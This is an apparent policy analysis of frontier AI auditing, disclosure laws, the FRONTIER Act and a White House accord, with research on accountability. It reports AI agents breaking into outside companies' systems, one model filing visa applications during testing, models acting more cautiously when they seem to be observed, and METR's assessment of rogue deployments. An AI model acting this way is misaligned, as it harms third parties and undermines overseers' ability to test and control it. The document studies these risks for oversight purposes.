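Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote this kind of auditing. It launched in January 2026 and has raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that runs pilot projects and does not aim to become the industry's auditor. AVERI's staff helped write AEF-1, a first standard for outside evaluations of AI, which covers matters such as conflicts of interest and the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard"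 and wants a more detailed and demanding one.

An evaluator who tests a model through its owner's systems reveals the questions to the owner, who could then train the model to answer them. The owner will not hand over the model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone who has them can run the model. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested a way around this practical obstacle.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* explains how AVERI and Google kept AVERI's questions and the weights of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite secret. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's operator cannot read. Both parties first approved the code that would run there, and the hardware then produced a proof that the enclave was running only that code. The encrypted questions and the model weights entered the enclave only after this proof was produced.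 Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions.

The method still required some trust in Google. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's proprietary code would stay closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and checked the proof from the hardware. The encryption slowed the computation by less than 5%, and agreeing contracts and reviewing code was the larger burden. The model was small enough to run on a single chip, so the method has not yet been shown to work on the largest models.

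The pilot removed one reason for refusing evaluators access, but the public did not learn from it whether the model was safe, because AVERI gave its results to Google privately and published no safety score. The pilot also covered only model testing, whereas AAL-2 differs from AAL-1 mostly in access to records and people.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to examining whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and the results of an exercise in which a METR staff member worked inside Anthropic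 to look for weaknesses.

METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to veto.

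It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It predicted that such deployments would become harder to shut down in the following months, and described a tentative plan to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

This is good evidence that competing companies will give an outsider confidential information for a common assessment. METR could also examine systems that companies use internally and may never sell. But it deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so a reader cannot tell which managed the risk best. METR also said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, since any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

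### Are the claims precise enough to audit?

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that the science is not yet ready for auditing because there are no standardised claims about risk to check. Cotra is mainly concerned with loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A company may report that its model scored well on tests of its behaviour, but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests. No company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control.

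Cotra wants outsiders to spend less effort verifying companies' statements and more effort producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong and look for ways to test them, as scientists do. For example, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Cotra and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board where the AI agents had communicated, according to MINT Research. Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can.

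Advocates of auditing can reply that many useful claims are narrow enough for an auditor to check, such as that a company ran the tests it promised before a release, or that a filter stops a certain kind of request. Brundage and colleagues urge companies to publish more claims of this sort. The auditors they describe would also choose their own tests and follow up on unexpected results, which is close to what Cotra wants.

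The reply works for the ransomware claim but not for the broadest conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes a sample opinion in which the auditor agrees with the company that the risk from its models is currently low. If nobody knows how to measure that risk, the auditor cannot verify the company's judgement and can only add a second expert judgement, which may still be worth having.

Auditors also lack standards to audit against. Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 January 2027, according to Stan, to put in place their own minimum standards for technical safety controls, but they are due to hire their auditors a month before that.

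### Can auditors keep pace?

AI companies also change their products much faster than most audited businesses. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that rate, a four-month audit of one model would end after the next had been released. A company can change a filter or give a model access to a new tool in far less time.

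There are also too few qualified auditors. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that auditors given a million documents but no access to staff will get nothing done.

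The models may also be getting harder to test. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models were somewhat more cautious with people they took to be employees of AI companies, though the differences were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not, so an auditor has less warning that a test result may not reflect ordinary use.

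Brundage and colleagues propose addressing the problem of speed by checking different things at different intervals. An auditor might review a company's decision-making and safety culture once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to watch for changes in filters and settings. Gomez and colleagues likewise expect findings about governance to stay valid longer than findings about a model, which can quickly become outdated when people discover new ways around its safeguards.

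Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed starting evaluations while a model is still being trained. Its evaluators would examine intermediate versions of the model, its training data and the developer's response to warning signs. According to MINT Research, Apollo argues that this would not delay a release and could reveal scheming that appears during training but that tests of the finished model would miss.

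These proposals would keep an auditor's knowledge of a company reasonably up to date. They help less with the public's main question, whether the newest model is safe, because answers to it become outdated fastest. Extensive continuous monitoring is part of AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult in January 2026. Until such monitoring is practical, auditors can learn more about how a company makes decisions than about its newest model.

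### When a clean audit reassures too much

Financial auditors have long struggled with what they call the expectations gap. The public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less than that. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to prevent enormous accounting scandals, as warnings for AI.

The gap could be wider for AI. A typical AAL-1 conclusion might be that, in three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would have looked at one system for a short time and could not have detected deliberate concealment, but a customer could easily mistake this conclusion for a finding that the model, or the company, is safe. A company might then face less scrutiny after a weak audit than it would have without one.

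The proposed remedy is for every report to state its assurance level, its exclusions and the conditions under which it lapses. An insurer or a government buyer could use this information, and might insist on AAL-2 for hospitals or defence. It would probably help the general public less. Financial auditors already distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, yet the expectations gap has persisted. Labels are more likely to work if somebody publicly withdraws an opinion when it lapses. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that shows each company's auditor and that auditor's latest conclusions, and a supervisory body that could inspect auditors and revoke their credentials.

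### What internal audit can add

A company can also set up an internal audit function, whose staff check its risk management and report directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Such functions are standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. Gomez and colleagues think internal audit could fill a gap at frontier developers, where outside assessments have focused on models and security certificates. Internal auditors could check whether staff can access an unreleased model without permission, whether monitoring systems record what they should, and whether anyone can override a decision to delay a release.

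The main advantage of internal auditors is access. They already work at the company, they can repeat their checks every month, and showing them sensitive systems is less of a security risk. They can also examine models in internal use long before an outside evaluator hears of them. The European Union's code of practice gives companies a reason to appoint internal auditors, since signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages its systemic risks adequately.

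Internal auditors are much less independent than external ones. Even if the company hires outside specialists to do some or all of the work, they still report to its board. If the board ignores a warning, the public may never learn that there was one. Brundage and colleagues therefore do not accept internal audit alone as credible assurance. They cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner as evidence of what can happen when a company certifies too much of its own work under commercial pressure.

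The White House accord also calls for internal checks. Each company is to form a team to monitor model safety by the end of the year. According to Stan, each should also aim to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance by the end of January. The monitoring team could do some of the work of internal audit if it can report problems directly to that committee. If it answers only to the executives who decide on releases, an auditor will need to examine it like any other part of the company.

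## The case for binding rules and penalties

An auditor can examine only what a company lets it see. A company can also withdraw from a voluntary audit, as METR acknowledged of its own pilot, exclude an awkward subject, or release the model despite a bad finding. Supporters of binding rules conclude that neither published reasons nor voluntary audits constrain a company that is free to refuse or ignore them.

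In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) credit OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing the hacking incidents of summer 2026, but argue that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another. The argument is more convincing for Anthropic's incidents than for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's security team had already noticed suspicious activity. Freedman also has an interest in the remedy they propose, since he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI companies.

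### When misreporting pays

Economists often analyse rule-breaking by comparing the gain with the expected punishment, an approach that Gary Becker made standard in 1968. Suppose a company gains an amount G by giving a false account instead of an honest one. Let p be the probability that someone detects and proves this, and F the total cost to the company if they do. Misreporting pays when

G > p × F

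The expected penalty for an offence is the probability of detection (p) multiplied by the size of the penalty (F), so it deters little if either is very low, even when the other is high.

Publishing an explanation mainly raises the chance that a company is caught deceiving the public (p), because it gives people a definite statement to check, although outsiders know little about the company's internal tests. It can also raise what the company loses if caught (F), because a false statement damages trust more than silence does. An audit raises p much further for anything within its scope, but doesn't change F unless somebody acts on the findings. A law can raise F through fines. It can also raise p by requiring audits, letting investigators demand documents or protecting whistleblowers, and it can reduce what the company gains from deception (G) by stopping it from selling a product it released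 on the basis of a false account.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives serious help with cyberattacks. Reporting this honestly would delay the release while the developer improved its safeguards, at a cost of $60 million. If the developer hides the result and someone finds out, it will lose $100 million in business, plus any fine. The chance of discovery is 5% without an audit and 40% with one.

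| Arrangement | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered | Expected cost | Does hiding the result pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Publication and a $1 million fine | 5% | $101 million | $5.05 million | Yes |
| Publication and a $100 million fine | 5% | $200 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Compulsory audit and a $1 million fine | 40% | $101 million | $40.4 million | Yes |
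| Compulsory audit and a $100 million fine | 40% | $200 million | $80 million | No |

With the audit, any fine above $50 million would make honesty cheaper for the developer, but the fine would have to exceed $1.1 billion without it. The audit also has to be compulsory, because the developer could otherwise exclude the cyberattack tests from the audit and bring the chance of discovery back to 5%.

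### Eight minutes of revenue

California, New York and Illinois all cap the fine for a first violation of their frontier AI laws at $1 million. In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Even if prosecutors caught every offence, a $1 million fine would deter only misreporting that gained the company less than that.

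California legislators had considered much larger penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier bill, SB 1047, capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, initially set a maximum of $10 million, but legislators cut it to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

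They also exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects developers who make honest mistakes, which are likely in such an uncertain field. But it also makes violations harder to prove, since much of what companies publish about risk is judgement.

A fine is only part of what a company could lose. A court order to stop selling a model could cost it far more. Victims can sue for damages under ordinary liability law, and a false safety report could help them prove their case. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds a possible loss of goodwill among users, and notes that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. Executives may also obey a law because it is the law, or because they fear for their own careers. The fine is too small relative to revenue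 to deter much by itself, so most of the deterrence must come from these other sources.

The formula also assumes that the company knows the truth and chooses to hide it. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins only months after they happened, so a heavier penalty for lying would not have made it report them sooner, though a duty to monitor its tests properly might have.

### Laws that compel publication and laws that compel checking

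The three state laws cover similar dangers. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Each state places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act instead applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

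| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | State officials; no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | State officials; no compulsory audit | $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
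| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours; commission an annual audit | An independent auditor, and state officials | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

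The California and New York laws mainly require AI companies to publish and report information. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) points out that California's law goes a little further, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. But if a company skips a promised test and says nothing, the Attorney General will probably need a whistleblower to find out, although critics have already alleged breaches based on public documents.

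An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, but only from 2030, to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law does not require audits.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, created an audit requirement with no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the developer must publish an overview and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. In the formula, the audit requirement raises p but leaves F almost as low as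 in California.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The EU's AI Office can go further. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk, and can ultimately restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed such an assessment, or they have searched and found no qualified evaluator. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

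The European fine also grows with the company. Three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days of revenue, while the fine under the state laws is eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the European fine would be fewer than eleven days of current revenue, because the EU uses the previous year's turnover.

Several states are also preparing to rely on AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for AI verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license such auditors. The Coalition supports these measures and advised legislators on some of them.

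### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would make checks compulsory at the federal level for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with two levels of outside review.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year. As in Illinois, the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. The company couldn't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and would have to give the auditor unredacted documents and access to staff.

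A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to choose and hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only internally. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

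At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so that the company could not suppress it. The company would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommended repairs, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the response was adequate. If the IVO learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within a week. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

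The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days at a time, with written reasons and court review. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

Most other violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million for each day they lasted, and a court could order the company to comply. A 90-day violation could therefore cost up to $90 million, or about twelve hours of Anthropic's revenue. The emergency orders would deter companies more, since they could remove the whole gain from releasing a dangerous model.

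The bill would punish a company for refusing access, failing to respond to an IVO or misrepresenting its response, but its list of violations does not include declining to make a recommended repair. The Commerce Department's regulations might change this, because they must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory. Otherwise, a company could openly reject the recommendation and face no penalty unless the danger became imminent.

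The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. People who were seriously injured, or who had a family member killed or seriously injured, could sue only over wilful misconduct. This may persuade more organisations to assess models, but it would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for doing it badly.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told legislators in September that the company supports parts of the bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. In June it had proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism", according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for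 Security and Technology.

In return, the bill would protect developers by barring states from imposing new obligations on them concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would probably displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, though state attorneys general could help enforce the federal law.

In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if it became law in December 2026, federal audits might start only weeks before those in Illinois, because developers would have a year to hire their first auditors.

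### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied instead on a voluntary accord with six AI companies. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) on 29 September 2026. The other signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

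Mascellino describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, including hacking, during training and after release. An internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls too. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these groups and make sure the company acts on them.

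On paper, the accord covers more of a company's internal organisation than the state laws do, but it creates no legal duties or fines. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

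The accord became more specific in December, when the companies accepted deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards. They also agreed to announce by 31 December how they would introduce controls to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Dated promises are useful because everyone will know if a company fails to name an auditor, though it will be much harder to know whether the auditor examined anything important.

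Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not specifying who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope, receive a favourable report and still keep the same promise as a company that commissioned a thorough examination. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance, so it could gain business from the accreditation and professional standards that Desai recommends. The gap is still real, and it matters more because the accord has no regulator who could reject a poor audit.

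Academics disagreed about the voluntary approach. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California, who thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

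The government has since pressed the companies harder. In October, its AI task force told them to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products. The task force acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Officials also test some models before release under a framework they have not published. A company that depends on the government for contracts or permissions may find such requests hard to refuse, even without a fine, but that pressure lasts only as long as officials choose to apply it.

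### The case against binding rules

Opponents of binding rules worry first about cost. The auditor's fee is small for a large developer, but delay can be expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If an extra check delayed a release and cost the company 1% of one week's revenue, it would lose $13 million, more than twenty times Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for a basic audit. Companies would also need staff time for compliance, and their lawyers might discourage employees from writing down doubts that a regulator could later use against them.

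Small developers have less revenue to cover these costs. Desai, who favours stronger standards, warns that smaller firms might be unable to afford an expensive assurance process. Differences between state rules add to the burden. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe an "emerging patchwork" of rules in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The existing laws partly address this objection. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. The companies' support suggests that they can bear the costs, though large companies can also benefit from rules that growing competitors find harder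 to meet.

The argument against fixed promises also applies to fixed laws, because a required test may soon become useless and companies would still have to run it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this problem by licensing verifiers and letting them propose and update their own methods. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it the most promising bill so far for this reason. But the problem returns at the licensing stage, because the bill requires the Commerce Department to find that an IVO's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable levels of risk. If Cotra is right that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, officials who read this requirement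 strictly could license no one, while those who read it loosely would be giving government approval to methods that might not work.

Opponents also argue that American rules would restrict American companies while Chinese developers carried on. If the United States lost its lead as a result, the most capable models could come from companies that American regulators cannot reach and that may take fewer precautions. Trump made a broader version of this argument on the day he signed the accord, saying of AI that "we can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot".

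The force of this argument depends on how much a rule slows development. Publishing a framework or admitting an auditor need not delay a model, whereas an emergency order would. Common rules might also help with competition at home. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its competitors might not pause too. A law that applied to all American developers would remove that worry about domestic rivals, but not about Chinese ones unless the two governments agreed on limits. So far they have agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

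Finally, companies may meet the letter of a rule without becoming safer. A law that punishes a developer for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. Its lawyers can replace a specific commitment, such as testing every model for six weeks, with a statement that it will conduct "appropriate" tests. An auditor would then confirm full compliance every year. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies, which allows them to commit to less in the former than in the latter.

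The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for frameworks. An IVO could also reject a vague framework. But an IVO that rejected too many might struggle to find clients, because the developers it assessed would choose which IVO to hire.

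## Does having to explain a decision change it?

Karnofsky thought that having to explain changes to safeguards made his colleagues at Anthropic less likely to weaken them. If he is right, publishing reasons restrains companies even when nobody can punish a bad explanation. But if companies decide first and find their reasons afterwards, publishing those reasons informs readers without changing the decision.

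### What psychologists have found

Psychologists have tested for decades how having to explain a decision affects the person making it. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and concluded that the effect depends mainly on when people learn that they must explain themselves, and to whom. People think most self-critically when they learn this before forming an opinion and do not know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached the decision than about how it turned out.

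Tetlock's explanation is that people avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who knows what the audience thinks can simply agree. Someone who doesn't know has to imagine objections from several sides, and may change the decision as a result. But a person who has already taken a position gains little by looking for its weaknesses, and abandoning it may look like a lack of conviction, so most of the effort goes into defending it.

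In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested whether having to justify a view changes it. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some expected to remain completely anonymous. The rest expected to justify their views to another participant, whose own views were liberal, conservative or unknown to them. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the other half afterwards.

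Coders then scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that executions were barbaric scored 1. One who wanted the worst criminals executed but worried about killing an innocent person scored 3, and nobody scored 7.

| When participants wrote their thoughts | No audience | Audience of unknown views | Liberal audience | Conservative audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
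| Before stating a position | 1.56 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| After stating a position | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

Expecting an audience whose views were unknown raised the score by about half a point for people who had not yet committed themselves to a position, and lowered it by a quarter of a point for people who had. With no audience, it made no significant difference whether people had already committed themselves. So people's thinking narrowed because they had to defend a position, not merely because they had taken one.

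Participants who knew the audience's views tended to shift their own towards them. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, the average was 4.80 with no audience, 5.49 with a liberal one and 4.37 with a conservative one. The shift occurred only when participants wrote their thoughts first.

The experiment measured how many sides of a question people considered, not whether they made better decisions. The participants also risked only an awkward conversation. Higher stakes may make people more defensive. Tetlock and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people put the most extra money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

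*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, reports that accountability has many desirable effects on individual decisions. However, 83% of this research took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples. Tetlock is less optimistic than the review. He told Government Executive (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical, and that most forms do not improve judgement.

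The few experiments with professionals have had mixed results. In one, described in Utrecht University's *Behavioral studies of public sector accountability*, professional regulators who had to account for their judgement remembered information more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. But in *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, accountability could lead managers to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

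### Documents written before and after a release

These findings are about individuals, but many people take part in a company's decision. If the findings also apply to companies, the effect of an AI company's documents should depend on when its staff start thinking about them.

A safety framework is the explanation best timed to influence decisions, because it comes before the models it covers. Everyone who later works on a release knows that outsiders can compare the decision with the text. But a framework is also a commitment, and if the company comes to dislike what it requires, staff may focus on explaining why it no longer fits. Anthropic's long justification for dropping its promise to pause may be an example of this. It may also be that, as Karnofsky sees it, the company had learned that the promise was a mistake.

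A system card comes out with the model, when the decision to release is final. It can still affect that decision if staff know months earlier that they will have to report a certain test, and if someone drafts the section on risks while the company can still delay the release. A card that a team writes in the last week before a fixed launch date is closer to the second row of the table above. Accounts of incidents always come after the failure, when the people who know most about it also have the most reason to defend themselves.

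California's rule on changes to frameworks lets developers publish their justification after the change, so they don't have to write down their reasons before they decide. Requiring the justification first would add little work and would fit the evidence better.

Anthropic's risk reports fall in between. Staff know that another report is due within months, but in it the company will also have to state where it has departed from the last one. Tetlock told Government Executive that accountability helps when people don't feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Each new report adds to that pressure.

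Staff at a frontier developer also know who their audience is, and can predict fairly well what METR, investors and large customers will say. The experiment suggests that they will lean towards the views of whichever audience matters most to them. That is bad if this audience wants the model released, but a team that leans towards a cautious reviewer may add a safeguard even if it hasn't thought any harder about the risk.

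Explaining how a company made a decision can also become a routine. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes two ways an agency can judge intelligence analysts: on their methods or on whether their forecasts came true. Judging methods is fairer when luck plays a large part, but it can turn into "bureaucratic rituals" that mainly impress superiors. Judging results encourages people to manipulate them. For example, when managers at Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose every year, they shifted the timing of shipments to produce a steady rise.

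Readers have few results to judge when the risk is catastrophic. A developer could carelessly release ten dangerous models and, by luck, cause no catastrophe. Readers therefore have to judge the developer's methods, and a well-written report can mislead them by describing a process that never changed a decision.

### "Comply or explain" in British companies

British company law has long required companies with shares listed in London to follow a code on how to run their boards or explain publicly why they don't. The idea is that a company with a good reason to depart from the code can explain that reason, and shareholders will judge it.

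*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) examined how this worked at 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Average compliance with eight of the code's provisions, such as having a separate chair and chief executive, rose from 77% to 91%. It rose most for two provisions that were new or stricter in the 1998 code. The share of companies whose directors' contracts had notice periods of a year or less rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%.

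The explanations were much weaker. Companies gave no reason for about two in ten departures. For most provisions, they gave a general reason for another six in ten and a reason specific to their circumstances for only two in ten. GlaxoSmithKline explained that it kept longer executive contracts partly because they included restrictions protecting its intellectual property, which is specific enough for a shareholder to dispute. Reuters said that it had no senior independent director because it considered one "unnecessary at present". Arcot and colleagues counted a reason as specific without asking whether it made business sense, so the share of sound reasons may be lower than two in ten.

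Companies also rarely improved their explanations. Most repeated the same one every year until they complied. Of the companies in the sample that stopped complying, only one gave a specific reason that was more than a temporary difficulty such as a sudden resignation.

Arcot and colleagues think shareholders were paying little attention to the reasons. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned over 12 percentage points a year more than shares in the rest, after adjustments for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. Investors who read the explanations closely would have bought the better-performing shares and sold the others until the gap shrank. The calculation did not adjust for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the true gap may be smaller.

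The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions for years and explained these departures poorly or not at all. Shareholders apparently did not object while the business did well. They pressed for change only after a series of profit warnings that started in 2004, and the company appointed its first non-executive director the following year.

The code may well have changed how companies ran their boards, though there was no comparison group because every large listed company was subject to it. If it did, the pressure came from a standard that somebody else had written and that shareholders could easily check compliance with. The quality of the companies' reasons seems to have mattered little. Most published explanations from AI companies lack that outside pressure because the company wrote the standard as well as the explanation.

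The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that maintains the code, reviewed 100 companies and found that 25 had disclosed a departure from it and that explanations were increasingly clear and specific (FRC, 2025). The FRC has a stake in this conclusion because it promotes the code's flexibility as a strength.

The FRC's guidance of March 2026, *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting*, is less reassuring. It reports that several companies had claimed full compliance when they had plainly departed from a provision. Others justified keeping a chair who was not independent by saying that the chair led the board effectively. The FRC wants a company to describe its circumstances, say what it does instead and why, admit the risks, and say when it expects to comply. That list seems reasonable, but some companies still fall short of it after more than thirty years of "comply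 or explain".

### When disclosure changes behaviour

The best-known evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County. Before 1998, the county inspected kitchens but few diners saw the results. It then introduced window cards that showed each restaurant's result as a letter grade, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100. Cities in the county adopted the cards at different times, so Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie could separate the cards' effect from other changes. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), they found that the cards raised inspection scores and made restaurants' revenue sensitive to their grades.

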